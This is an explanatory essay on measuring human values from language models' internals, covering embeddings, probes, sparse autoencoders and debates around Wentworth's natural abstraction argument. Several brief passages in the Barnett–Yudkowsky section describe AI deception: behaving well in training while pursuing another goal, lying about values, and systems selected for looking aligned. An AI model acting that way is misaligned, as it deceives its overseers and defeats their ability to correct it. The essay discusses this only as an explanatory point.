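# Reading human values from the internal representations of AI models

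## What does it mean to read human values from a model?

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text by training on a large amount of human writing. It represents words and sentences as long lists of numbers, and researchers have found ways to read some of those numbers as a record of what people approve of, condemn and prefer. Social scientists use the technique to study culture. AI safety researchers are interested in it because an AI system that is supposed to act on human values needs evidence of what those values are.

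*Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example using BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers fed BERT questions about whether one should do various things, and reduced the list of numbers it computed for each question to a single score between -1 (don't) and 1 (do). Stealing scored -0.6. They also put their questions to people, who could answer only yes or no, and rescaled the answers so that -1 means everybody said no. Their answers put stealing at -0.8 among 29 students and -0.7 among 234 people on a crowdsourcing website.

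BERT learned mostly from English books and English Wikipedia, and nobody asked the people who wrote them what they think of stealing. Schramowski and colleagues attribute the norms in the model to this unknown group of writers, and they warn against taking moral advice from the model. It is therefore unclear whether the -0.6 measures what people think of stealing or something else.

### Value learning and the alignment target

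Value learning means having an AI system infer what people value from evidence, instead of giving it a full specification. One argument for it is that specifications can go badly wrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which announced Nate Soares's paper on value learning, says that a machine will act as programmed, and that the program may fit its makers' intentions poorly. One agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

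The alignment target is whatever developers mean to align a system with. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six candidates: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, and values, meaning what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it. These can easily conflict. For example, a smoker who tells a shopping assistant to order cigarettes has given an instruction and revealed a preference, but the order may go against the smoker's interests.

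*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) distinguishes three problems: choosing a target, finding out what people actually want, and the target changing, partly because AI systems themselves change what people want. Reading values from a model tries to solve the second problem. It cannot solve the first, because a fact about what people value does not by itself settle what anyone should aim for.

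### Surveys, choices and ratings

Surveys ask people about their values directly. The best-known weakness of this method is that respondents tend to give answers that make them look good. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* notes that respondents understate drinking, drug use, tax evasion and racial bias, and may overstate how often they go to church. The effect can be stronger when an interviewer is present.

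Choices are harder to fake, but many different values can explain the same behaviour. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) imagines a man called Ben who takes a can of anchovies off a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Someone who already knows that Ben hates anchovies can guess that he misread the label, but they must have learned about his dislike from something other than this choice.

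Ratings are the evidence AI companies use most directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or grade a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their grades, and training then pushes the first model towards answers that would score well. But a rating need not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an annotator who has to grade a routine greeting will produce a grade, and survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they hold no opinion. Raters who do hold a view may be grading different things, as when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces the pull towards agreement to particular mixtures of claims, users and instructions rather than to a general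 taste for being agreed with, so the familiar complaint that raters reward flattery seems too broad.

### What a model's internals might add

The World Values Survey, the largest academic survey of its kind, has run in waves since 1981. The Policy Institute at King's reports in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world* that the survey has had over 450,000 respondents in 120 countries, and that the next British wave has a £1 million grant. By comparison, scoring one more phrase with an existing model costs almost nothing. Large models are also trained on text from far more people than any survey reaches, although nobody selected those people as a sample.

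The readers of 1900 can no longer be surveyed, but a model trained only on their surviving books and newspapers might preserve some of their attitudes.

The last attraction is that a researcher can ask questions nobody has thought to ask before. De Font-Reaulx would much rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom, but has never had occasion to show it by running away from one. Behaviour doesn't reveal such preferences, and questionnaires mostly don't cover them. With a model, anyone can type in "a scorpion in the bedroom" and get a number, but the ease of getting a number is no evidence that it means anything.

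The wish to look good can affect what people write as well as what they tell a pollster. Writers have no interviewer in front of them, but they do have readers, and a newspaper column or forum post is in some ways more public than a poll answer.

### The working vocabulary

A corpus is the body of text a model learns from, such as all of Wikipedia or a century of newspapers. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector. The learning procedure adjusts these vectors until words that people use in similar contexts have similar vectors. "Tea" and "coffee" get similar vectors because both appear near "cup" and "hot".

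In the simplest embeddings, "bank" has the same vector whether the text is about money or rivers. A large language model computes new vectors as it processes a sentence, one set at each layer. These vectors are called activations, and "bank" has different activations in "the bank raised its rates" and "we fished from the bank".

A direction is a line through the vector space along which some property varies, as latitude varies from south to north on a map. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) retells the textbook example for gender, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" and adding the difference to the vector for "king" gives a result near "queen". To get a direction for moral approval, a researcher might pick seed words for the two ends, such as "kind" and "honest" against "cruel" and "corrupt", and subtract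 the average vector of one group from that of the other.

A projection is the number that says how far a vector lies along a direction, like how far north a hiker has got, ignoring any drift east or west. If the direction *m* has length 1, the projection of a vector *u* is

*u · m* = *u*₁*m*₁ + *u*₂*m*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*m*ₙ

Real vectors have hundreds of entries or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the approval direction is (0.8, 0.6), the vector for "stealing" is (-4, 1) and the vector for "killing people" is (-5, -1). The projections are -2.6 and -4.6. Dividing both by 4.6 gives about -0.6 for "stealing" and -1 for "killing people".

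These vectors are invented, but Schramowski and colleagues rescaled their scores in the same way, with "killing people" as the end of the scale. The model's -0.6 means that stealing is about six-tenths of the way from zero to killing, while the people's -0.7 means that roughly 15 in 100 answered yes. Because the two scales have different units, close scores on a single action show very little. A serious comparison has to check whether the model and people rank many actions in the same order.

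A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. Given the activations for a thousand polite emails and a thousand rude ones, training finds the weights that best separate the two groups, and the probe can then sort new emails. *EasySteer* (2025) sets out the linear version, which is again a projection, but onto a direction learned from labelled examples instead of seed words. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

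A feature is a direction in a model's activations that appears to stand for one recognisable concept. A famous example is the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's AI model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers use the word loosely, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) concede in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that it still lacks a satisfying formal definition. Some concepts also don't fit on a straight line, and Lee and colleagues describe models in which the days of the week lie on a circle.

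A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary of features. A paint shop does something similar when it mixes any shade a customer brings in from a few squirts out of a long rack of pigments. In symbols, an activation *h* becomes approximately

*f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

where each *d* is a dictionary item, each *f* says how much of it to use, and nearly every *f* is zero. With a probe the researcher names the concept in advance. With a sparse autoencoder the dictionary comes first, and somebody has to look at what sets off each item and give it a label. The rewriting loses some of the original, and as Sharkey and colleagues note, the dictionary often has no item for the concept a researcher wants.

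Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs, to test whether that direction affects its output. For example, a researcher could add a politeness direction while the model drafts a reply to a complaint about a late parcel, and check whether the reply becomes more polite. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes steering as a way to induce a desired behaviour. How well steering works depends on whether the property lies along one line in the model's activations, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) stresses.

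A base model has only learned to predict text. Given "Dear Sir, I regret to", it continues the letter. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that will write the letter on request. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual process. The company trains the base model further on examples of ideal responses, then rewards it for answers that score well on several signals, including whether users like them. Values read from the model after post-training may therefore reflect the company's decisions as well as the text the base model learned from.

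### Four things a reading might measure

Suppose a researcher gets a number for "smoking" out of a model. It could be a measurement of at least four different things.

| What the number might measure | Meaning | In the case of smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Word use | How people use words in a corpus | Old advertisements put "cigarette" next to "smooth" and "mild" |
| Perceived norms | What people believe others approve of | A smoker thinks colleagues frown on the habit |
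| Held values | What people themselves value | The smoker enjoys it and means to carry on |
| Reflective values | What they would value on reflection | The smoker would stop if better informed about the harm |

All four can be true at once while pointing in different directions, so each step from one to the next needs its own evidence.

A word's vector is learned from how the word is used, which may not reveal the norms people perceive. In a corpus full of crime reports, "stealing" often appears near "police" and "prison". Its vector may record that people condemn theft, or only that courts deal with it, and we can't tell which from the vector alone. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) defines norms as shared rules or expectations that guide behaviour. To show that a direction tracks norms in this sense, a researcher has to ask people what they think others approve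 of and compare their answers with words' scores along that direction.

Perceived norms are in turn an unreliable guide to the values people hold. When people exaggerate how often they go to church, their answers are better evidence of what they think respectable people do than of their own attendance. The yes-or-no questions in the BERT study have a similar problem, because a "no" to stealing can express a personal conviction or repeat a rule that everybody knows. The difference hardly matters for stealing, but it might matter a lot for eating meat or working on a Sunday. Anonymous answers help, and so do choices that require people to give something up, though Edelman and colleagues observe that putting a career before relationships looks the same whether the motive is ambition or pressure from other people.

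The step to reflective values is the hardest. The smoker in the table comes from de Font-Reaulx, who leaves open whether an AI should serve the want the person has or the one they would have with accurate beliefs. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly notes that preferences come in layers, from passing to long-term, and that it is unclear which layer should have authority. Researchers can collect some relevant evidence by giving people the facts and time to think, asking them again, and seeing whether they stand by the new answer. But somebody still has to decide what counts as being well informed or thinking clearly, and Gabriel argues that correcting people's preferences is therefore no longer a purely empirical exercise. Corrected preferences aren't guaranteed to be benign either, since a person can know all the facts, reason well and still want to hurt someone.

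## Why would a model that predicts text contain human values?

Most text is about people, and people act on what they care about, so predicting text involves values even though the task doesn't mention them. Suppose a woman in a story finds her brother reading her diary. Anyone who knows that people hate this can make a decent guess at what happens next, and a model that predicts such stories well must have learned something similar.

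In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth built a longer argument on this idea. He asked whether AI systems might turn out to be aligned with human values if developers kept using their existing methods, and put the chance at about 10%. Much of the argument is about the narrower question of whether a model that only learned to predict would represent human values in a form that somebody could find.

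### From prediction to values

Wentworth imagines a simulation of some people that is accurate down to the last molecule. The simulation predicts everything these people will do, including what they do because of their values, so it must contain all the information about their values that the people themselves contain. Similarly, a less detailed model that predicts a world with people in it well enough has to correctly represent whatever in people makes them value things.

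A researcher still couldn't use the simulation to find out what anyone values, because it would be a vast list of molecular positions with nothing to indicate which of them amount to loving one's children. Wentworth therefore separates learning values, which any good enough predictor does, from pointing to them, which requires a rule for picking them out of everything else in the model. He thinks pointing is the hard part. More predictive power doesn't help with it, because the simulation already predicts perfectly.

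The argument only covers models that have to predict people. As one commenter observed, an AI could be good enough at physics to be dangerous without containing human values. The argument applies better to language models, since people wrote most of what they learn from.

### Trees and natural abstractions

A molecular simulation of a forest has the same defect. It contains all the information about trees, but no part of it corresponds neatly to "tree". By contrast, Wentworth points to real neural networks in which a single neuron, or a direction across a few neurons, responds to trees, although nobody taught them the concept. This happens with various designs and datasets, so he looks for the explanation in trees rather than in any particular network.

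His explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, meaning a summary of the information about a thing that matters far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in an oak makes no difference to someone across the field, because the random motion of the air wipes out its effects. The height of the oak does make a difference, for instance to where its shadow falls. To put this in symbols, let *X* be the full description of the oak and *Y* something far away. A summary *f*(*X*) is a good abstraction if it predicts *Y* as well as the full description does:

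*P*(*Y* | *f*(*X*)) = *P*(*Y* | *X*)

The abstraction is natural if roughly the same summary works for many different choices of *Y*. A gear is an even simpler case than a tree. It has a huge number of atoms, but the rest of the machine depends on little more than the gear's angle of rotation.

A network with limited capacity can't track every detail, so it does better to compute summaries and reuse them. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that many different learners, including people and neural networks, will arrive at the same summaries, because the world determines which details have little effect far away. If the hypothesis holds for human values, a model might represent them in a form as simple as a direction in its activations, and a probe or a sparse autoencoder might find it. An engineer could then try to use that representation as the goal of an AI's planning.

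The hypothesis is still imprecise. AISafety.info's *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis?* (2024) says that nobody has a good technical definition of it. The equation above also doesn't specify how much error to allow or what counts as far away.

### Wentworth's odds

Wentworth suggests that human values are one separable part of the information in the concept of a human, roughly as branching patterns are in the concept of a tree. Evolution produced human values as a pile of rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce, which seems to count against any neat summary of them, but Wentworth replies that evolution produced trees in the same messy way. He gives a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems will end up with a simple embedding of human values, which means a compact representation that someone could pick out.

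Wentworth later said that nearly everyone had missed the distinction between human values and their inputs. He was confident that the *inputs* are natural abstractions, because people care about trees, cars and other people, not quantum fields. He was much less sure about values themselves, since cultures disagree about values far more than about what counts as a tree. In another comment, he said that the 70% was for the claim about inputs together with the hypothesis itself, and raised it to at least 85%. The misreading is partly understandable, because the post attaches the 70% to human values.

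The correction matters greatly for measurement because a model with clear concepts of diaries, brothers and privacy can represent the scene in the story accurately without having any single direction for how bad it is. The 85% is a reason to expect that researchers will find representations of the things people care about in a model, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they can measure how much people care, or whether people are for or against something.

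The overall 10% also depends on what happens when developers train the predictive model further on human feedback. Wentworth gives a system that represents human values simply a 10 to 20% chance of pursuing them after this training. Multiplying by the original 70% gives 7 to 14%. He roughly halves the total for the long run, because an AI aligned by luck would still have to help align its successors.

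### Which human values?

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, commented that "human values" could mean at least two things. One is what an ideal philosopher would conclude after very long reflection. Byrnes doubted this is a natural abstraction, because he could look at ten examples of it and not know what they had in common. Another is whatever people mean when they use the words. A model that reads enough text will learn that meaning, so in that case we don't need the natural abstraction hypothesis. But the everyday concept is full of contradictions, and Byrnes would not want to live with an AI that maximised "human values" in the sense of the average YouTube video. He expected a lot of showy virtue from it and little improvement to the world, and he thought 10% was much too high.

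This is a good objection to making an AI pursue the everyday concept, but a much weaker one to measuring it. A social scientist who studies how people talk about right and wrong wants to record the contradictions too. Byrnes's comment suggests that a text model will capture word use easily and reflective values hardly at all, with perceived norms and held values somewhere in between.

Beren Millidge, who has a background in neuroscience and machine learning, argues that people's values are mostly concepts they learned from language. In this account, the brain's cortex learns to predict what a person sees and hears, much as a language model learns to predict text. People constantly talk about values and parents deliberately teach them, so a child forms clear concepts of honesty and loyalty and associates them with words like "good" and "right". The brain's reward circuits then attach to these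 concepts, and the child starts to want to be honest. Reward also spreads to associated concepts. Someone who likes one policy and keeps hearing it mentioned alongside an unrelated one tends to start liking the second too. Millidge uses this to explain why political opinions come in bundles.

If Millidge is right, a language model learns its value concepts from much the same material as people do, so we should expect its concepts to resemble ours. Millidge calls the account speculative. Text supplies the concepts and their associations, but people's actions also depend on reward circuits, bodily needs and old habits, which often override those concepts. Values read from a model may therefore match what people profess more closely than what they do.

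### One morality or many?

Associations differ between cultures, and some people conclude from this that values can't be natural abstractions. In a LessWrong discussion of the natural abstraction hypothesis, one participant argued that there are infinitely many valid moralities, so the world can't determine a single one the way it determines the concept of a tree. Another replied that the hypothesis might explain which concepts people use to state norms without settling which norms they should adopt.

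*Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?* supports this answer by arguing that a model has to predict people in order to predict the whole internet. Its author struggles to imagine a simpler set of concepts that would allow this without including betrayal, autonomy or fairness. Two people who disagree about whether a tax is fair are both using the concept of fairness, and a model needs that concept to predict either of them. But it also needs to represent their disagreement. A researcher who projects "this tax" onto a single fairness direction gets one number, which may not match either person's view.

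The AI researcher davidad goes further in a *Dialogue* with Gabriel Alfour. He thinks that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models stopped merely mirroring human values and learned a natural abstraction of what it means to be good. That would be good for safety, but it would make the models less useful for studying people, because their internal representations would reflect what is good instead of what people think is good.

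### Concepts that match only up to a point

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a weaker claim by analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar shapes, because both need to swim fast. Octopuses hunt in the same sea but look nothing like them, because they have no backbone. Learning systems may likewise develop similar concepts when they face similar data and pressures, and different concepts when their designs differ. For example, image classifiers label ordinary photographs of apples as people would, but a change to the pixels that people barely notice can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. Classifiers that learn from several resolutions of each image at once are much harder to fool. To make one mistake an elephant for a dinosaur, an attacker has to colour the elephant green and add spikes. A model's concept of goodness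 might similarly match ours in everyday cases but differ from ours when an AI optimises hard for it.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth also gives a 10 to 20% chance to the more pessimistic view that advanced AI will think in concepts alien to ours. He attributes this view to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). If it is correct, tools for reading a model would find only weak correlations that fail in new situations.

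Yudkowsky himself replied more mildly that he would not be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects much less overlap for concepts that depend on how the thinker itself works, such as "easy to understand", and he includes human values among these. One commenter objected that an AI which predicts people has to model how they work anyway. That seems right for language models, although a model could predict someone's values without having a similar concept for its own use.

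There is some evidence that models' abstract concepts differ from ours. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the kinds of association that people and 21 language models produce for abstract concepts. People's answers correlated with other people's at about 0.92, but even the best models' answers correlated with people's at only about 0.37, and larger models did not reliably match people more closely. The study looked at what the models wrote, so their activations might be closer to human concepts than their answers are. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that scale alone will make models' concepts match ours.

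### What people value and what they approve of

A model that predicts people well will represent both their values and what they say about values, including what different groups say, because the text is full of such statements. One commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that if developers then train the model on people's ratings, a concept of what people *say* is good may fit the ratings better than a concept of what they value.

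Wentworth's answer depends on the ratings being noisy. If raters are careless, their ratings only roughly match what they value. A model that already represents human values can fit these ratings fairly well by using that representation, and may never learn enough about the raters' habits to do better. The ratings must be accurate enough for the model to connect them to human values but too noisy for it to learn the raters' habits, and Wentworth concedes that there may be no level of noise that meets both conditions. He also worries that developers who keep whatever seems to work will select systems that are good at looking aligned.

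A researcher who trains a probe on people's answers has the same problem, since the probe may learn what people tell researchers, and more answers of the same kind won't fix that. The researcher could instead test the probe on cases where people's public statements differ from their private choices, and check which of the two its output matches.

### Knowing a value and pursuing it

A model only needs to know what people value for us to measure those values in it. Alignment requires more, and people disagree about how much progress towards it language models represent. Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty of specifying values with a story in which someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre. The wish is granted, but nothing guarantees that she survives. People care about too many features of an outcome to list them all in a wish.

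Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) argues that GPT-4 made specifying human values look easier than MIRI's researchers had suggested. GPT-4 could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, and anyone could ask it to, so developers had something close to a usable function for scoring outcomes. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand them.

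Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict human approval easily. In his view, the complexity of values matters because developers have to get all of it into an AI's goals, and getting it into the AI's knowledge does not achieve that. Barnett answered that he had never made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

Another participant summarised Barnett's position as saying that a program can now refer to human values with a line of code that queries GPT-4 about what is good. A critic responded that code to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Barnett's defenders thought the comparison was unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a model built into the AI could use all of the AI's knowledge.

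There is a general reason to expect training to improve an AI's knowledge without necessarily improving its motivation. False beliefs lead to bad predictions, so training corrects them, but an AI can be excellent at astrophysics without caring about human welfare. Critics of this argument note that developers choose what training penalises, and can penalise bad behaviour as consistently as bad predictions. But an AI with some other goal may behave well during training because it expects to benefit, so good behaviour alone doesn't show that it cares about human welfare. A better model of the world doesn't necessarily help either, since it makes bad goals easier to represent along with good ones.

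These replies don't refute Barnett's narrow claim, because it concerns judgements that people can consult. *alignment is proven tractable* similarly argues that conveying human values to a machine has become a tractable problem, though not a solved one. The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that learning language at scale also teaches a system that a promise binds the speaker, and that such learning leaves large models with strong tendencies towards following human norms. But a con artist also knows that promises bind people, so knowing a norm is not enough to make a system follow it.

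Barnett's evidence consists of the model's answers, and he accepts that an AI could understand values and still lie about them or stay silent. This is one reason to read a model's activations instead of only asking it questions.

### Testable predictions

If values are natural abstractions, separately trained models should contain similar value features. But many developers train on much the same web text, so the similarity could come from quirks of that text. Models trained on different languages or historical periods would provide a better test. Similarity scores also need careful interpretation. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* describes how researchers there examined what the scores meant when they revisited a claim that capable models converge on a shared representation, and found a more complicated picture. For moral concepts, *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories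 in Large Language Models* (2026) reports only partial transfer of probes between two models.

Finding a value feature should also take few examples. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has 65,536 features and exactly one tracks moral approval. If the others matched people's yes-or-no judgements only by luck, each new judgement would eliminate about half of those remaining. After 16 judgements, about one wrong feature would remain on average, and after 26 the chance that any remained would be about one in a thousand. In practice, many features match people's judgements for a reason. Features for illegality, rudeness or bad news would fit most of the same judgements, so eliminating them would take many more examples.

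The feature's scores should then match people's judgments about cases unlike those researchers used to find it. *BACH-V* (2026) tests something like this with ten values and six models. It trains probes on abstract descriptions, then checks whether they detect the same values in concrete events. Unusual cases are especially informative. One of Wentworth's commenters predicted that two image networks would often disagree about borderline trees, such as logs and plastic Christmas trees. For values, the borderline cases include a cruel but legal eviction and a lie that spares someone's feelings. A feature for illegality and a feature for disapproval will both score theft highly, but they should score the eviction differently.

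## How do word embeddings measure cultural associations?

Social scientists compared scores like these with people's judgements before large language models became common. They used word embeddings, which give each word a single fixed vector, and mostly studied class, gender and race. Later attempts to find a direction for right and wrong use much the same arithmetic.

### How word2vec places words

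The best-known program for making word embeddings is word2vec, developed at Google. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) describes two ways to train it. In one, the program predicts a missing word from the words around it. In the other, known as skip-gram, it predicts the surrounding words from a single word. Given "lawyer", it should learn to assign a high probability to "office" and "client" and a low one to "giraffe".

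Skip-gram keeps two vectors for each word: *v* for when the word is the one it sees, and *u* for when the word is a possible neighbour. It estimates the probability that a word *c* appears near a word *w* as

*P*(*c* | *w*) = exp(*u*_c · *v*_w) / Σ_k exp(*u*_k · *v*_w)

where the sum runs over every word *k* in the vocabulary. The vectors start out random, so the first predictions are bad. After each prediction the program adjusts the vectors slightly, to make the words that really appeared more probable.

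The sum takes a long time to compute because a vocabulary can contain millions of words. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) replaced it with the easier task of distinguishing a real neighbour from a few words drawn at random. A single computer could then train on more than 100 billion words in a day.

The formula also explains why two words can be close without ever appearing together. *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2019) gives the example of "doctor" and "lawyer", which can both appear near "work" and "office". Because a word affects the predictions only through its vector, a vector that predicts these neighbours well for one word will also do so for the other, and training pushes the two vectors towards the same place. An embedding can therefore contain associations that no single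 writer ever stated.

Words with opposite meanings also appear in similar contexts. People describe both stepmothers and remarks as "kind" or "cruel", so we should expect the two adjectives to have fairly similar vectors. A word's closeness to "kind" is therefore weak evidence that writers approve of what it names.

### Cosine similarity

Researchers usually measure closeness by the angle between two vectors. The cosine similarity of *a* and *b* is

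cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

where |*a*| is the length of *a*. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they point in opposite directions. Length makes no difference, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1. If both vectors already have length 1, the cosine is just *a* · *b*, which is the projection of one onto the other.

### From antonym pairs to a direction

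Kozlowski and colleagues wanted to know how Americans' shared ideas about social class changed during the twentieth century. They measured a word's association with wealth in five steps:

1. Choose pairs of opposites that differ in wealth, such as "rich" and "poor", or "priceless" and "worthless".
2. In each pair, subtract the vector for the poor word from the vector for the rich one.
3. Average the differences.
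4. Normalise the average, which means dividing it by its own length so that its new length is 1.
5. Project other words onto this direction, after normalising their vectors too.

The subtraction removes what the two words have in common. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* (Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues, 2022) uses gender as an example. The vectors for "man" and "woman" are close because both words refer to people, and subtracting one from the other leaves mostly the difference in gender.

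Suppose an embedding has only two dimensions, with "rich" at (0.8, 0.6) and "poor" at (-0.6, 0.8). The difference is (1.4, -0.2), which has a length of about 1.41, so the normalised direction is about (0.99, -0.14). If "tennis" is at (0.6, 0.8), its score is

0.6 × 0.99 + 0.8 × (-0.14) ≈ 0.48

If "boxing" is at (-0.28, 0.96), its score is about -0.41. In this invented example, people write about tennis as a richer sport than boxing. Tennis has a positive cosine with both seed words, 0.96 with "rich" and 0.28 with "poor", and its score depends on the difference between the two cosines.

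With real text, measuring an association well takes several word pairs. Kozlowski and colleagues chose 42 pairs for wealth by reading five thesauruses, two of them from the early 1900s. Scores from directions built on a single pair had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with people's ratings of class. Adding pairs helped a lot at first, but 40 pairs were not much better than 10. Matching the rich words with the poor words at random made the results only slightly worse.

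### Do people make the same associations?

The researchers asked 398 people in the United States to rate 59 items, including steak, opera, golf, plumbers and the name Jamal. Respondents rated, for example, how working class or upper class a steak is on a scale from 0 to 100. They also rated how masculine or feminine the items were, and how white or African American. The researchers then correlated the average ratings with the items' scores in three embeddings.

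| Text the embedding learned from | Class | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's collection of books, 2000–2012 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Google News | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Web pages | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The gender scores closely match people's ratings. The class scores account for only about a third of the variation in the ratings, and the race scores depend heavily on the text. One likely reason is that "black" and "white" are also colours. The researchers also converted the books to lower case, which merged "Black" with "black" and left five pairs for race instead of seven.

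Agreement with people's ratings also varied widely by topic, which the averages don't show. When people clearly rated one sport as higher class than another, the Google News embedding ranked the two in the same order 96% of the time. For occupations, the figure was only 61%, where chance is 50%. The weak result for occupations matters in a study of class because jobs are a large part of what class means.

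To test an embedding of older text, the researchers used a 1958 study in which 30 college students had rated 360 common words on 20 scales, such as hard–soft and good–bad. They compared the ratings for 349 of these words with an embedding of books from the 1950s. The correlation was positive on all 20 scales and above 0.6 on six, including good–bad, kind–cruel, beautiful–ugly and true–false. It was lower on scales like rounded–angular, where the students had put most words near the middle. Larger tests are needed to show how far this agreement extends to other beliefs.

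### Class in a century of books

Kozlowski and colleagues then trained a separate embedding for each decade from 1900 to 1999. They used five-word strings from the Google Ngram corpus, which draws on about 6% of all books ever published but contains only short strings of words. For each decade, they built directions for wealth, education, cultivated taste, status, employment (owner or worker), morality and gender. The cosine between two directions measures how closely books associated the two concepts, such as being educated and being rich.

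Most of these relationships barely changed in a hundred years, although the economy changed enormously. The exception was education, whose association with wealth was weak in 1900 but stronger than that of any other direction by the 1990s. In the early decades, this association depended on refinement. Among words that were equally associated with refinement, those more associated with education leaned slightly toward poverty. By the end of the century, education was associated with wealth regardless of refinement.

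Individual words moved much more than the directions did. The scores of the 50,000 most common words usually correlated above 0.9 between consecutive decades, but only between 0.6 and 0.7 from the 1900s to the 1990s. In the early books, "earl", "bishop" and "governor" were among the words most associated with being an employer, and by the end "speculator" and "mogul" had replaced them.

Some associations differ from the facts. Wealth had a feminine association throughout the century, even though men earned and owned more. In the 1900s, "perfume" and "jewels" were among the nouns that scored highest for wealth, and both were strongly feminine. The researchers attribute this to rich men displaying their money through their wives and daughters. But they also warn against explaining every result after the fact. For example, "patient" scored as a strongly working-class word in the 1990s for no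 known reason.

The morality direction was close to education and taste, and moderately close to status and wealth. Owners had a worse moral association than workers. The link with status may come partly from the choice of seed words, because those at the moral end included "noble" and "chivalrous", which have long described rank as well as virtue.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure associations that people may not report. Participants sort words as quickly as they can by pressing keys, each of which is shared by two categories. Most people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do, and the difference in speed measures how much more strongly they associate flowers with pleasantness.

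Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, designed a version for embeddings, and *Science* published the study in 2017. It replaces reaction times with cosines. Let *A* be a set of pleasant words and *B* a set of unpleasant ones. The association of a word *w* is

*s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) = mean of cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − mean of cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*

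If *A* contains only "rich" and *B* only "poor", this is the score from the tennis example before dividing by the length of the difference. The test then compares two equal-sized sets of target words, such as flowers *X* and insects *Y*:

*d* = [mean of *s*(*x*, *A*, *B*) over *X* − mean of *s*(*y*, *A*, *B*) over *Y*] / standard deviation of *s* over all the words in *X* and *Y*

To test whether *d* could be due to chance, the researchers split the target words into two new sets in every possible way and count how often the gap is larger than it was for the original sets.

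For example, suppose two flowers score 0.3 and 0.1 and two insects score -0.1 and -0.3. The means differ by 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so *d* is about 1.8, close to its maximum of 2. If all four scores were ten times smaller, *d* would be the same. It measures how cleanly the two sets separate, so it can be large even when the differences in the cosines are tiny.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied the test to a GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion words from the web, using the same words as the original psychological studies wherever they could. GloVe is an alternative to word2vec that starts from counts of which words appear near each other. They got similar results with word2vec.

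| Association | People | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names more pleasant than African American names | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Men with career, women with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Men with mathematics, women with arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Men with science, women with arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

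All six associations have the same direction in the embedding as in people, which is strong evidence that ordinary text contains them. Their sizes can't be compared directly, as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues say, because the variation is between people in the human studies and between words in the embedding. So 1.81 in the embedding against 0.72 in people doesn't mean that the web is more sexist than the people who took the test. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) adds that, according to a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues, the embedding test systematically overestimates bias.

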